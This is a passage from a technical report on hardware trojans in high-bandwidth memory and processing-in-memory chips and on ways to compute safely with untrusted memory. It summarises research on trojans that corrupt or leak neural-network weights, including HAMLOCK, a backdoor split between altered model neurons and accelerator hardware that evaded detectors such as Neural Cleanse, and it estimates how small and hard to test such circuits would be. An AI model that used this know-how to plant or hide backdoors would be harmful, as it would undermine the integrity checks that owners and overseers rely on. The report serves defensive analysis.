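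Caches normally make this slow by handling most requests before they reach the DRAM, but PIM operations go straight to memory. In simulations, two cooperating programs used these operations to pass secret messages at up to 14.16 megabits per second, as much as 5.41 times faster than the best earlier method based on main memory. In another simulated attack, a program monitored DNA analysis software and inferred properties of a person's genome with 96% accuracy.

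These attacks reveal access patterns, from which an attacker can learn little about a dense language model because it reads the same weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model is more exposed because which experts it uses depends on the text.

Operators who trust the memory maker can still defend against timing attacks by not running strangers' programs on the same memory, or by using defences that remove the timing differences. The two fastest defences that Kanellopoulos and colleagues tested slowed programs by 15% and 26% on average. Operators must also restrict access to the memory region that controls HBM-PIM's modes, because a program that could write there might start the units or replace their instructions. None of these measures would stop a malicious circuit that the maker built into the chip. Such a circuit could alter results even if the owner's software were the only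 program on the machine.

### How much a DRAM die could hide

PIM units may seem an unlikely place for a trojan because they are small and slow, and DRAM processes are bad at making dense logic. Venieri and colleagues attribute the units' short instruction set to this limited density. *Memory Coupled Compute*, a Samsung talk (Sury, 2022), also lists as drawbacks that the units support few operations and either reduce the memory's capacity or enlarge the die. Samsung gave up half a die's capacity to fit 32 simple units, so it has a strong reason not to waste space.

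Elaborate tampering is less likely because each processing unit serves only two memory banks and cannot access the rest of the model. A circuit that identified a particular model and selected the most damaging weights to change would need information from many units, and therefore extra wiring between them.

A simple trojan would need much less. Each unit already holds about 5,400 bits in its registers and instruction buffer, so a circuit that stored one 64-bit pattern would add little more than 1% to that storage, plus some logic to compare it. The lack of a comparison instruction wouldn't prevent this, because it limits only the programs that customers can run, and a hidden circuit could have its own comparison logic.

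The low speed isn't much of an obstacle either, because a PIM unit receives at most 300 million blocks of data per second, while a trojan in an HBM4 base die would have to keep up with about 3 billion on each channel. In the layout that Christ and colleagues describe, each bank holds complete matrix rows, so one unit could alter an output of the model by itself.

An inspector who imaged a PIM die could compare its 32 identical units with one another, and a unit with extra circuitry would stand out. If the maker had added the same circuit to all 32, the inspector would need to compare them with Samsung's design, and would have to trust that the design itself had no Trojan.

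## Trojan experiments on stacked chips, memory controllers and in-memory computing

A web search in December 2026 for trojans in HBM base dies found no laboratory demonstrations or real cases. That is weak evidence that such trojans don't exist, because few people outside the memory makers can examine a base die closely, and a company that found a trojan might have good reasons to keep quiet. None of the trojan studies discussed below uses a commercial PIM chip such as Samsung's or SK hynix's.

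Documented incidents are also scarce for AI hardware in general. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs but acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep learning accelerators.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Rowhammer Vulnerability of a HBM2 DRAM Chip* summarises tests that caused Rowhammer bit flips in a real HBM2 chip, with large differences between its channels. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025) projects that software could heat chosen parts of a stack with short bursts of intense activity. Both attacks would work on a stack that contains no Trojan. The evidence on malicious circuits comes from simulations and from reprogrammable chips used in place of the real ones.

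### Trojans split between layers

By 2017, researchers studying stacked chips in general, rather than HBM specifically, had modelled three types of trojan based on TSVs. In their case studies, the trojans could affect power and delay enough to sabotage a stacked chip. They also described a possible trojan with parts in different layers, which could use up bandwidth or leak information between layers.

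*Comprehensive Analysis on Hardware Trojans in 3D ICs* (Zhang, Dofe and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea of a split trojan, in which the trigger can be in one die and the payload in another, or several dies can each hold part of the trigger. Manufacturers usually test each die by itself before stacking, and a payload does nothing during that test if its trigger is in another die. According to the paper, tests after stacking concentrate on faulty connections between the dies. HBM makers test finished stacks more thoroughly, but they too are looking for defects rather than trojans.

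In this threat model, the attacker works at a company that makes the dies, makes the connections between them or bonds the stack. The bonding company, which for HBM is the memory maker, is best placed to attack because it handles every die.

Zhang and colleagues tried out several split trojans, none of them in a real stack:

- **Heat as a signal.** An FPGA switched on a heat source, and a nearby temperature sensor then caused a password system to reset. This took 6 minutes 52 seconds in a setup that imitated the poor cooling of a stack, and 11 minutes 12 seconds with a heat sink that imitated a flat chip.
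- **Altered data.** Four FPGAs on two boards represented four layers. Trojan circuits in two of the layers together let false image data through to a third, where they could defeat a check that compared images.
- **A leaked key.** In a circuit simulation, a trojan passed an encryption key to another layer and changed the power consumption by less than 2.5%. In a related FPGA test, an attacker with 6,000 power measurements recovered all 16 bytes of the key. Without the trojan, the same attack recovered 14.

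The altered-data experiment is the most relevant to weight integrity, because data changed as it moved between layers. It ran on real hardware, but external wires replaced the TSVs and no layer contained DRAM. The key-leakage experiment is less impressive than it first appears, because the untampered circuit already leaked most of the key.

The researchers also simulated a detection method designed for flat chips. It measures a chip's current during two periods in which the circuit goes through the same states. A clean chip should give nearly the same reading both times, apart from noise, so a larger difference suggests a trojan. They expressed the result as:

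confidence = (difference with trojan − difference without trojan) ÷ difference without trojan

A positive value means that the method detected the trojan.

| Size of the target circuit | Flat chip | Stacked chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | +31% | −22% |
| 2 blocks | +12% | +13% |
| 4 blocks | +13% | −61% |
| 6 blocks | +80% | −24% |
| 8 blocks | +48% | −29% |

The method detected the trojan in all five flat designs but only one of the five stacked ones. Enlarging the trojan from 20 to 80 registers didn't make it detectable in the stack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the greater electrical noise in a stack, but they also put the trojan and its target in different layers of the stack, so the noise may not be the only cause. These results come from a single 2011 method, and later researchers have improved detection in stacks by analysing a signal's frequencies instead of its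 changes over time.

Halder and Ray wrote in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* (2025) that researchers have studied trojans in flat chips extensively but have done comparatively little work on trojans in interposers and TSVs.

An HBM customer who inspects only the base die might find just half of a trojan. Samsung could split a trojan between its own base die and a core die, but a dishonest TSMC employee couldn't do the same to an SK hynix stack without help from inside SK hynix.

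### A trojan in the memory controller

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues designed a trojan for the memory controller, the circuit that connects an accelerator to its DRAM. Their attacker sells a ready-made controller to a company building an accelerator. All the other hardware and software is trustworthy, and the attacker knows nothing about the model that will run on the accelerator.

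Earlier designs, including Clements and Lao's, assumed that the attacker knew the model and could influence the software. Zhao and colleagues' weaker assumption fits HBM better, because a memory maker often finishes a stack before anyone has trained the model it will hold.

The trojan monitors memory traffic to work out which data are the input image. It can do this because an image-recognition network processes its layers in a regular order, which produces a recognisable pattern of reads and writes. The image makes up only 1.23% of the traffic for AlexNet, an early image classifier, so identifying it leaves the trojan much less data to search. If the image contains a certain kind of geometric pattern, the trojan sets some of the network's intermediate results to zero as the controller writes them to DRAM, but leaves the weights unchanged.

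In tests, the trojan recognised its trigger images every time, even after the researchers added noise or cropped, scaled or slightly rotated them. It also activated by mistake on about 256 (0.02%) of the 1.28 million ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. (The paper's text gives 0.2%, but its table and the later journal article support 0.02%.) A version that checked for two patterns made no mistakes. When the researchers imitated the payload in software, accuracy fell by more than 90%.

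The researchers synthesised the circuit, using design software to convert their description of it into logic gates and estimate its area, but did not manufacture it. The trojan would occupy about 800 square micrometres on a 28 nm process, or 0.088% of a memory controller. They modelled the controller on a 22 nm process, where the trojan would be smaller, so this percentage is probably a little too high.

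A year later, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, let the attacker choose the network's wrong answer. Their trojan replaces part of the input image with a small stored patch and blanks out the area around it. The network then output the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, more than 80% of the time on the four models used to design the patch and more than 60% of the time on four others. Without the trojan, the same patch succeeded less than 2% of the time. The more capable trojan needed 0.24% of the controller's area, mostly to store the patch.

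This research matters more now that NVIDIA plans to put the memory controller in the base die. A company that tampered with such a controller would have the same access to requests, addresses and data as the attacker in these papers. The patterns would be harder to recognise in a standard base die, which receives only scattered requests.

The recognition method probably wouldn't transfer directly to a large language model. It depends on an input image and on the layer structure of image classifiers, and it is meant for accelerators with only 100 to 300 KB of on-chip memory. A data-centre GPU keeps far more of its intermediate results on the chip and spreads the rest over several stacks, so each base die would receive only part of the data. However, a language model's memory traffic is also very regular, which might make it easier to recognise.

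An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from a language model also faces the problem that the most useful change depends on the model, which may not exist when the factory makes the chip. Researchers concluded in 2024 that a trojan in a general-purpose accelerator would therefore have to be programmable. An attacker who only wants to make the model worse doesn't have this problem, because setting enough intermediate results to zero would damage almost any network.

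### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

Amgain and colleagues solve the problem of the unknown model differently, by assuming that the attacker has access to both the model and the chip. Their attack, HAMLOCK, is a backdoor, so the system behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, in this case a small square in an image. In an ordinary backdoor, the altered weights both recognise the trigger and produce the wrong answer, but HAMLOCK separates these tasks.

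The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the square is present. The rest of the model ignores these values and still classifies the image correctly. A trojan in the accelerator monitors the same neurons and, when their values are high, pushes the output towards the attacker's chosen class.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers of up to 1,000 classes:

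| Measurement | Altered model alone | Altered model with the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images given the attacker's label, one neuron | 0.6% or less | 100% |
| Triggered images given the attacker's label, three neurons | 0.6% or less | 93% to 100% |
| Loss of accuracy on ordinary images | Under 3 percentage points | Under 3 percentage points |

Two standard tools for finding backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected nothing in HAMLOCK's model. They also missed a conventional backdoor that the researchers used for comparison, so the split doesn't fully explain the result. The split made a clear difference against tools that examine the model's internal activity for each input. One of these tools flagged every triggered image for the conventional backdoor on three of the four datasets, but on HAMLOCK's model it flagged triggered and ordinary images at about the same rate.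 Retraining the model didn't remove the attack either, because the triggered images already had correct labels and the training had no error to fix.

The hardware evidence is weaker. Amgain and colleagues synthesised the trojan on a 45 nm process and found that it added at most 0.1% to the accelerator's area. It increased power consumption by less than 0.05% in two designs, but by up to 3.4% in a third, very compact one. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide such small changes, and that ordinary testing would almost never activate the trojan. They showed that the model half of the trojan passes inspection, but they ran no hardware tests to confirm that the chip half would too.

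The study covers custom chips for small devices, where the manufacturer may both install the model and build the hardware, and excludes commercial GPUs. HAMLOCK reads the neurons' values inside the accelerator. An ordinary base die would receive few of these values because many never leave the accelerator, but a PIM unit receives activations in normal operation.

Checking the integrity of a model's weights cannot always detect this attack. Amgain and colleagues consider two victims, one who trains a model and hands it to a dishonest manufacturer, and one who downloads a model that the attacker has already altered. If the hardware lets the owner read the weights back, the first victim could discover the changes by comparing hashes. The second victim's hashes would match, because the weights were already altered when the victim downloaded them. Buyers who run open-weight models from the internet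 are in the second victim's position.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects monitoring activations to also work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips. He told Help Net Security, in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, that his team was working on this and that a defence would need both verification of the finished silicon and monitoring while the model runs.

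### Stealing weights from analog memory

The experiments so far altered data or leaked a short key. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues used a trojan to steal a network's weights, in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (2023). Their target is a different kind of in-memory computing from Samsung's PIM. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage V to a cell with conductance G produces a current V × G, and a shared wire adds up the currents from a whole column:

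I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

The total current is the dot product of the inputs and the weights, and a converter turns it into a digital number. Converters use over 80% of the system's power, and their activity depends on the current they receive, so the chip's power consumption contains information about the weights. Normally many converters work at once and their signals overlap. The trojan keeps all but one idle, which lets an attacker with measuring equipment work out individual weights.

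The threat model assumes two dishonest parties. Someone at a design company or foundry inserts the trojan, and an accomplice later obtains a finished device, sends it special inputs and measures its power use. The accomplice needs to know the network's structure but doesn't need to know its weights.

Wu and colleagues simulated the attack on a 65 nm process with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They report recovering more than 90% of the weights, though not in every configuration. With one type of memory, the attack recovered only 64.1% of the weights at a lower converter resolution and 97.1% with two more bits. With another, the two extra bits raised the share from 94.4% to 97.8%. Despite the missing weights, the copied network's accuracy with 5-bit converters was within 2.65% of the original's for all four types of memory.

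These results concern only confidentiality, since the trojan doesn't give the network's users wrong weights. The system tested is also very different from HBM. Its network has 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so it has 41,000 weights. The method extracts weights one by one, and a model with 70 billion weights has 1.7 million times as many. HBM-PIM's arithmetic is digital, so its currents don't represent weights this directly.

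A trojan in HBM that leaks information through power consumption would need an accomplice who can measure the power, but no network connection, test port or malicious software on the accelerator. Such a channel would be far too slow for 70 GB of weights but could be fast enough for a 16-byte encryption key, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Leaking the key would matter if an owner encrypted the weights but had to give the base die the key, as StreamDQ would require.

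### Trojans in computing memory

Most other work on trojans for in-memory computing is conceptual. *Security Challenges of Processing-In-Memory Systems* (Arafin and Lu, 2020) outlines a trojan for logic gates made of resistive memory cells, which store bits as high or low resistance. One extra cell at the output can make a gate give the wrong answer, but the paper reports no measurements of this trojan.

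Arafin and Lu also point out that data changing without a write is a sign of a fault or an attack in ordinary memory, but PIM operations change stored data legitimately, so a monitor can't treat every unexpected change as suspicious. This also applies to PIM in DRAM, including HBM-PIM.

*Hardware Trojans of Computing-In-Memories* (2023) reviews trojans in SRAM and a magnetic memory, and proposes a trojan concept that targets their computing mode. A similar trojan in HBM-PIM could stay inactive while the chip works as normal memory, so a conventional memory test wouldn't reveal it.

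The lack of hardware evidence extends beyond DRAM. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) survey brain-inspired chips, many of which compute in memory, and describe the security of these chips as less explored than that of conventional systems. They classify studies by whether the evidence comes from simulations, FPGAs or fabricated chips. Readers can easily overlook this distinction when a paper reports a 100% success rate.

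### From these experiments to an HBM stack

| Study | Evidence | Effect | Main differences from HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Circuit simulation, and FPGAs standing in for stacked dies | Altered data between layers, leaked a key | No DRAM, and wires instead of TSVs |
| Zhao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | Software emulation and synthesis | Altered intermediate results or inputs | Image classifiers on small accelerators |
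| Amgain and colleagues | Tests of altered models, and synthesis | Altered outputs | Trojan in the accelerator, not the memory |
| Wu and colleagues | Circuit simulation | Leaked weights | Analog memory and a tiny network |

None of these trojans altered weights stored in memory. The attacker in the memory-controller studies can change data travelling in either direction, so could presumably change weights on their way to the accelerator. The researchers didn't measure the effect of this.

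The advantage of attacking from between the processor and the DRAM does carry over to an HBM base die, which sits there by design. A circuit in that position can change a neural network's results without altering the arithmetic, and it doesn't need to know the model in advance to do damage.

The circuits would probably be small in an HBM base die too. Putting a copy of Zhao and colleagues' trojan on each of a stack's 32 channels would take about 0.026 mm² in total, or 0.02% of a 121 mm² base die. StreamDQ's conversion blocks, a legitimate addition, would cover more than 150 times that area. A trojan built for language models might need to be much larger and still be small compared with those blocks. Area alone is therefore unlikely to prevent an attack or reveal one.

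It is unclear whether such a circuit could work at HBM4 speed. A trojan that only monitors traffic can fall slightly behind without consequences, but one that alters data must finish before the data leave the base die. Zhao and colleagues say that their payload adds no delay because the controller already holds outgoing data in a queue. They didn't test this at anywhere near the 3 billion blocks per second that pass through each HBM4 channel. Reads may also leave less time than writes.

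Power is similarly uncertain. Hu and colleagues estimate that their simpler trojan uses 37.5 microwatts, far too little to notice in a stack that consumes tens of watts. Power use would rise with the speed of the traffic and the number of copies of the trojan, but would probably remain small. Nobody has published a measurement from a logic base die under a working DRAM stack.

The least supported claim is that a trojan would pass a memory maker's tests. Wu and colleagues mostly argue from the designs of detection tools they couldn't run, and Zhang and colleagues simulated only one method. A trojan with a rare trigger should pass an HBM maker's tests, but one that slightly slowed a channel might not, since full-speed tests such as Samsung's can expose small timing errors. A convincing experiment would be to build a known trojan into a base die, stack DRAM on it and put it through the normal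 production tests. Memory makers and their foundries are best equipped to do this, but they have little commercial reason to publish the result.

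## Methods for computing with untrusted memory

Production tests would probably miss a trojan with a rare trigger, so an owner might prefer a system that stays safe even if the memory contains one. Some server CPUs are already designed this way and encrypt everything they send to memory. GPU makers mostly haven't done the same for HBM.

### HBM in confidential-computing GPUs

Confidential computing protects data while a processor uses it, even from the operator of the machine. The processor keeps code and data in a trusted execution environment, which other software can't read or change. It also issues an attestation report, a signed statement of its identity and configuration. NVIDIA's version extends the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

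HBM is inside that boundary. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, states that anything entering or leaving the GPU in confidential mode must be encrypted. The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with full confidential computing. NVIDIA engineers writing in Communications of the ACM say that the HBM in the package "is not encrypted", and that they consider it secure against common physical attack tools. Firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading protected memory, but the base die is behind those firewalls. The H100 also disables JTAG, a standard debugging port, but the base die has its own test ports. Nertney lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

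Attestation doesn't help much either. The engineers explain in Communications of the ACM that measuring the GPU's entire state would be impractical, so the attestation report covers only firmware and selected registers. A trojan in the base die doesn't have to change any of these.

According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic to and from external memory chips. The notes include no such statement about the Hopper GPUs or the B200, which use HBM. NVIDIA therefore seems to encrypt memory traffic only when it leaves the package.

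How the newest systems protect memory is less clear. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but this may not mean encryption, since the H100 protects its memory without it. AMD (2026) launched its MI400 GPUs with HBM4 and "advanced security". For Helios, the rack built around them, AMD lists "memory encryption", which could refer to HBM, the CPU's memory or both. In AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), CPU-side DRAM is encrypted with a separate key for each virtual machine, and accelerators join the trusted boundary through a protected connection.

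Even if AMD encrypts HBM, encryption alone doesn't protect the integrity of the weights. A base die that changed encrypted weights couldn't control the decrypted values, but the accelerator would decrypt the weights to wrong values and keep computing with them. Nertney warns of the same problem on the link between CPU and GPU, where altered encrypted data could cause silent errors.

### When the memory only stores the weights

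To detect changes, the accelerator also needs authentication. It computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can produce. Xiong, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *SecNDP*, describe the usual procedure for protecting a block of data:

1. The processor encrypts the block's address and a version number with its secret key. The result is a pad, a string of random-looking bits.
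2. It combines the data with the pad using XOR, which flips each data bit wherever the pad has a 1, and stores the result.
3. It computes a MAC from the key, the data, the address and the version number, and stores that too.
4. When it reads the block back, it regenerates the pad, recovers the data, recomputes the MAC and compares the two tags.

A base die without the key would hold only random-looking bits. To change a block undetected, it would have to guess the matching tag, which for a 64-bit tag has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of success. It couldn't pass off one valid block as another, because the address would be wrong. The version number stops it from returning an old block from the same address.

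Version numbers need protection as well, so processors keep them on the chip or verify them with a tree of hashes. Weights change only when an operator loads a model, so one version number per load is enough. But the KV cache and other intermediate results change constantly. *Seculator* (2022), a design for neural-network processors, gives every write a new version number and combines the MACs of many blocks into a 32-byte value. After the next layer reads the blocks, the processor checks that they match the set it wrote, regardless of the order of the reads.

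MACs take up storage and bandwidth. *SecDDR* (2022) reports that some recent products reduce this overhead by storing MACs alongside the error-correction bits. An 8-byte MAC adds 25% to memory traffic if each 32-byte read has its own MAC, but less than 1% if one MAC covers 1 KB. Since an accelerator reads weights in long runs, using one MAC per large block should work well.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. AES, the standard cipher, produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 3.3 TB per second HBM4 stack would need about 206 billion AES operations per second. A circuit that finishes one operation per cycle at 2 GHz would do 2 billion, so the accelerator would need roughly 100 of them for each stack. The accelerator can generate the pads while it waits for the data, so the delay would be small, but the circuits would take up area and power. By comparison, encrypted transfers from the CPU to an H100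 run at about 4 GB per second, so loading 70 GB of weights takes about 18 seconds. But this happens once, whereas the accelerator rereads the weights for every token.

This protection also works when the base die contains the memory controller, as in NVHBM, provided that the accelerator encrypts data and computes MACs before sending anything over the link. The controller can schedule, move, repair and refresh encrypted blocks without decrypting them. The MACs would let the accelerator detect corrupted data without relying on the controller's error correction or error log. The base die could still observe which addresses the accelerator reads, and it could stop working. If it refreshed rows too rarely, the resulting errors would fail the MAC check, which would halt the model rather than corrupt it.

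### Why encrypted weights resist arithmetic

The same procedure fails when the memory has to compute with the weights. If a weight is 3 and its pad is 10, the memory stores their XOR, which is 9. When the memory multiplies this by an input of 3, it gets 27. The processor can multiply its pad by 3 to get 30, but 27 XOR 30 is 5, and the correct product, 3 × 3, is 9. A base die that dequantized encrypted weights would have the same problem.

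Giving the memory the key would let it decrypt the weights before using them, but the memory would then have to be trusted again. Xiong and colleagues reject this option because it requires trusting several hardware vendors and adding security hardware to the memory.

Homomorphic encryption schemes allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the memory could compute an encrypted answer without access to the key or the unencrypted data. Xiong and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of 10,000 or more. *HE-PIM* (Gupta, Kabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.5 MB of data grows to more than 30 MB when encrypted. If a 70 GB model grew in proportion, it would fill about 117 of Samsung's 36 GB stacks.

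Gupta and colleagues implemented these operations on UPMEM's PIM modules. The modules' processors lack the 64-bit modular multiplication that the ciphers rely on, and each bank is too small for the encrypted data. The researchers project that with better multipliers and faster transfers between banks, such memory could outperform CPUs and GPUs at homomorphic encryption. Inference on encrypted data would still be far slower than ordinary inference. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't prove that the memory did the requested calculation.

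### SecNDP: splitting each weight in two

SecNDP, which Xiong and colleagues developed mainly at Meta, uses arithmetic that takes much less computation. Its threat model fits a malicious memory maker unusually well. Under this model, the processor is trustworthy, but the arithmetic units in the memory may contain a trojan that leaks data or returns wrong results.

SecNDP replaces XOR with subtraction. All calculations are modulo a fixed number, so they wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 64, the number after 63 is 0, and −7 is the same as 57. Take weights (3, 5), pads (10, 20) and an input of (2, 4):

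1. Before storing the weights, the processor subtracts the pads. 3 − 10 gives 57 and 5 − 20 gives 49.
2. The processor sends the input to the memory, which calculates 2 × 57 + 4 × 49 = 310. Modulo 64, this is 54.
3. Meanwhile, the processor regenerates the pads from its key and calculates 2 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 100, or 36 modulo 64.
4. It adds the two results. 54 + 36 = 90, which is 26 modulo 64.

The direct calculation, 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, also gives 26. The method works because each weight is the sum of a stored value and a pad, and multiplying by the input keeps the two parts separate. Cryptographers call this arithmetic secret sharing. The memory holds 57 and 49, and nobody can learn anything about 3 and 5 from them without the pads. The memory also receives the input, which in a language model consists of the activations, so SecNDP hides the weights from the memory but not the user's data.

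SecNDP reduces memory traffic because the processor receives one number from the memory instead of two weights. The processor still does as many multiplications as it would using the weights directly, because it multiplies every pad by an input. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that memory bandwidth is the main bottleneck in these workloads. That is reasonable for text generation at small batch sizes, when a GPU's arithmetic units are often idle. But the processor also has to generate pads as fast as the memory reads weights. Samsung's 2021 HBM-PIM stack reads 1,229 GB per second internally, so the processor would need to perform about 77 billion AES operations per second to keep up.

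In simulations with eight memory units, SecNDP was up to 7.46 times faster than an unprotected system without computing memory, and used 18% less energy. The simulations covered a recommendation model and an analysis of medical data. The scheme needs no changes to the memory's circuits, which is an advantage if the memory maker is under suspicion.

SecNDP works poorly with compressed weights because every stored value must be as wide as the modulus, which must be large enough for the final sum. In the example, 3 and 5 fit in three bits each, but the memory stores them as six-bit numbers so that the answer 26 fits. Multiplying a matrix row of 4,096 four-bit weights by eight-bit activations can produce sums that need about 24 bits. Each four-bit weight would then take up 24 bits, and a model with 70 billion weights would grow from 35 GB to 210 GB. If Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM had to read six times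 as much data, its eightfold bandwidth advantage would shrink to about 1.3 times.

SecNDP also requires whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so it wouldn't work with HBM-PIM's floating-point units.

### Checking a matrix product with a secret vector

An owner who cares about correct results more than secrecy has a cheaper option. Let W be a weight matrix and x an input vector. The memory returns y and claims that y = Wx. The accelerator chooses a secret random vector s and tests whether:

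s · y = (sᵀW) x

The owner can calculate sᵀW, a single row of numbers, from a trusted copy of the weights when loading the model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each test then takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The test is a form of Freivalds' algorithm, a standard way to check matrix products.

Suppose the rows of W are (3, 5) and (1, 2), and x is (2, 4). The correct y is (26, 10). If s is (7, 3), then s · y = 7 × 26 + 3 × 10 = 212. The precomputed row is (24, 41), and 24 × 2 + 41 × 4 is also 212. If a trojan changed the 26 to 27, the first calculation would give 219 and the test would fail.

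A trojan that knew s could choose errors that cancel out. To prevent this, the accelerator does the test modulo a large prime p, with each element of s chosen at random from 0 to p − 1. An error that isn't a multiple of p then goes undetected with probability 1/p. This is because p is prime, so once the other elements of s are fixed, exactly one of the p possible values for the element that multiplies such an error makes the errors cancel. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance is about 1 in 2.3 billion billion.

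Xiong and colleagues build a similar test into SecNDP. It uses successive powers of one secret number instead of a random vector, which saves storage. For m outputs, the chance of missing an error rises to at most m/p, because an equation of degree m has at most m solutions. The memory applies the same operation to encrypted checksums of the weights, so the processor can check the answer without reading the weights.

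This test takes so little computation that the owner can apply it to every result, which is a big advantage over recomputing a random sample. A trojan that altered one answer a year would be caught the first time. The test also covers weight integrity, because the precomputed row comes from the weights the owner loaded. If the memory multiplied correctly but used the wrong weights, the result would almost certainly fail.

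Anyone who knows both W and a precomputed row sᵀW may be able to work out s, so the accelerator must encrypt and authenticate these rows if it stores them in HBM. For 8-bit weights and the prime above, the rows add about 0.2% to the size of the model.

With floating-point numbers, the two sides of the equation won't match exactly, because they add numbers in a different order and so round differently. The accelerator therefore has to accept small differences. Suppose it uses only +1 and −1 in s, to avoid magnifying the rounding errors. If the errors in 4,096 outputs are independent, their sum is typically about 64 times the error in one output. A trojan could therefore change one output by dozens of times its normal rounding error and still pass the test. Testing smaller groups of outputs would limit such changes more tightly but take more computation. With only two possible values in s,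 two equal errors would also cancel half the time, so the accelerator would have to repeat the test with different vectors.

Integer arithmetic solves this problem, and chips such as LPDDR5X-PIM support it. With compressed weights, however, the memory would have to return an integer sum for each group of weights that shares a scale and leave the scaling to the accelerator. With 128 weights in a group, a row of 4,096 weights produces 32 sums instead of one. At 32 bits each, the sums take 128 bytes, a sixteenth of the 2,048 bytes that the row's 4-bit weights occupy.

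### Secret sharing on real memory chips

SecNDP's results came from simulations. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini, USENIX Security 2025) reports what it calls the first test of secret sharing on real PIM hardware, using 20 UPMEM modules with 2,560 small processors. Its threat model trusts the CPU and treats all memory as hostile, including arithmetic units that may inject faults. It excludes side channels such as timing and power.

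The main test was a ten-layer neural network with private inputs and public weights. A model owner who wants to keep the weights secret needs the reverse. The CPU subtracts a pad r from the input x and sends the difference to the memory, which multiplies it by the weights W. The CPU then adds W × r to the result to recover W × x. It can calculate W × r in advance because the pad doesn't depend on the input.

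| Workload | Speed compared with a secure CPU | Speed compared with unprotected PIM |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 14.66 times faster | 4% overhead at best |
| Recommendation model | 9.80 times faster | About 4% slower |
| Logistic regression training | 5.85 times faster | 4.91 times slower than the fastest version |
| Linear regression training | 2.64 times faster | 9.20 times slower |

The neural network result depends heavily on calculating W × r in advance. When the CPU calculated it during the run, the system was only 1.14 times faster than an ordinary CPU, because the CPU had to read all the weights itself. Advance calculation only moves that work to another time. The CPU also needs a new W × r for every input, because reusing a pad would reveal the difference between two inputs. A service with quiet periods can do this work then, but a data centre that generates text around the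 clock has no spare time for it. The comparison is also with a server CPU, not a GPU, which has far more memory bandwidth.

If the weights are private instead, the CPU can't do this work in advance, because it has to multiply the pads by an input it hasn't yet received. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues found that SecNDP's approach performs well in that case as long as the private matrix is much larger than the public input, which is true of weight matrices in language models.

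Secret sharing handles only linear steps, meaning additions and multiplications by known numbers. For other functions, the researchers used Yao's garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a logic circuit and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside. They computed a simplified version of logistic regression's activation function this way. The checksum can't verify this part, so the system checks the linear steps before and after it. The researchers suggest extending their method to transformers, the architecture of most language models, but didn't test one. Leaving the non-linear steps on the accelerator would probably be simpler, since the linear steps contain most of the arithmetic and almost all of the weights.

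### Memclave's trust in the hardware

*Memclave* (Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow), presented at the same conference in 2026, also protects computation on UPMEM modules. The adversary is the cloud provider and its software, including the operating system. On an ordinary UPMEM system, that software can load any program into the memory's processors and read their data.

Memclave uses two pieces of trusted software. The first is a small hypervisor that runs beneath the operating system and takes control of the registers that command the memory. A security chip on the motherboard records which hypervisor started, so that a customer can verify it remotely. The second is a loader inside each memory processor. It agrees on a key with the customer, accepts only programs authenticated with the proper key, and decrypts them inside the processor. The loader holds the system's master key in the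 registers of a dedicated thread to keep it away from customers' programs.

Most of the added time comes at the start. Loading an encrypted test program took 120 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for an unprotected one, and agreeing on a key took 13.6 seconds. After that, a neural network of realistic size took at most 1.5 times as long to run as it did without protection. Programs that also encrypt their data during a run slow down much more, because each processor handles only 15.4 MiB of encrypted data per second, about a ninth of its normal rate.

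Memclave gives the data's owner real protection against the cloud provider but almost none against the memory maker. Choudhari and colleagues assume that the hardware has no trojans, and they exclude counterfeit modules because UPMEM chips can't prove that they are genuine. The memory's processors hold the keys and the decrypted data, so a malicious circuit there could copy the weights or change a result.

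The researchers argue that their approach could extend to Samsung's HBM-PIM. Restricting who may send commands to the memory should carry over, and would help against malicious software. The loader looks much harder to transfer because it has to run a cipher and compare tags, and HBM-PIM's units have no comparison instruction.

### Matching the method to the base die

The methods that don't require trust in the memory suit different designs:

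| What the memory does | How to detect changes | Are the weights hidden from it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores and forwards weights, with or without the controller | A MAC over the stored data | Yes, with encryption | Fast cipher circuits on the accelerator |
| Converts weights, as in StreamDQ | A MAC over the converted values | No | The maker must fix and publish its rounding rules |
| Multiplies by the weights | A random test of each product | No | Integer arithmetic for an exact test |
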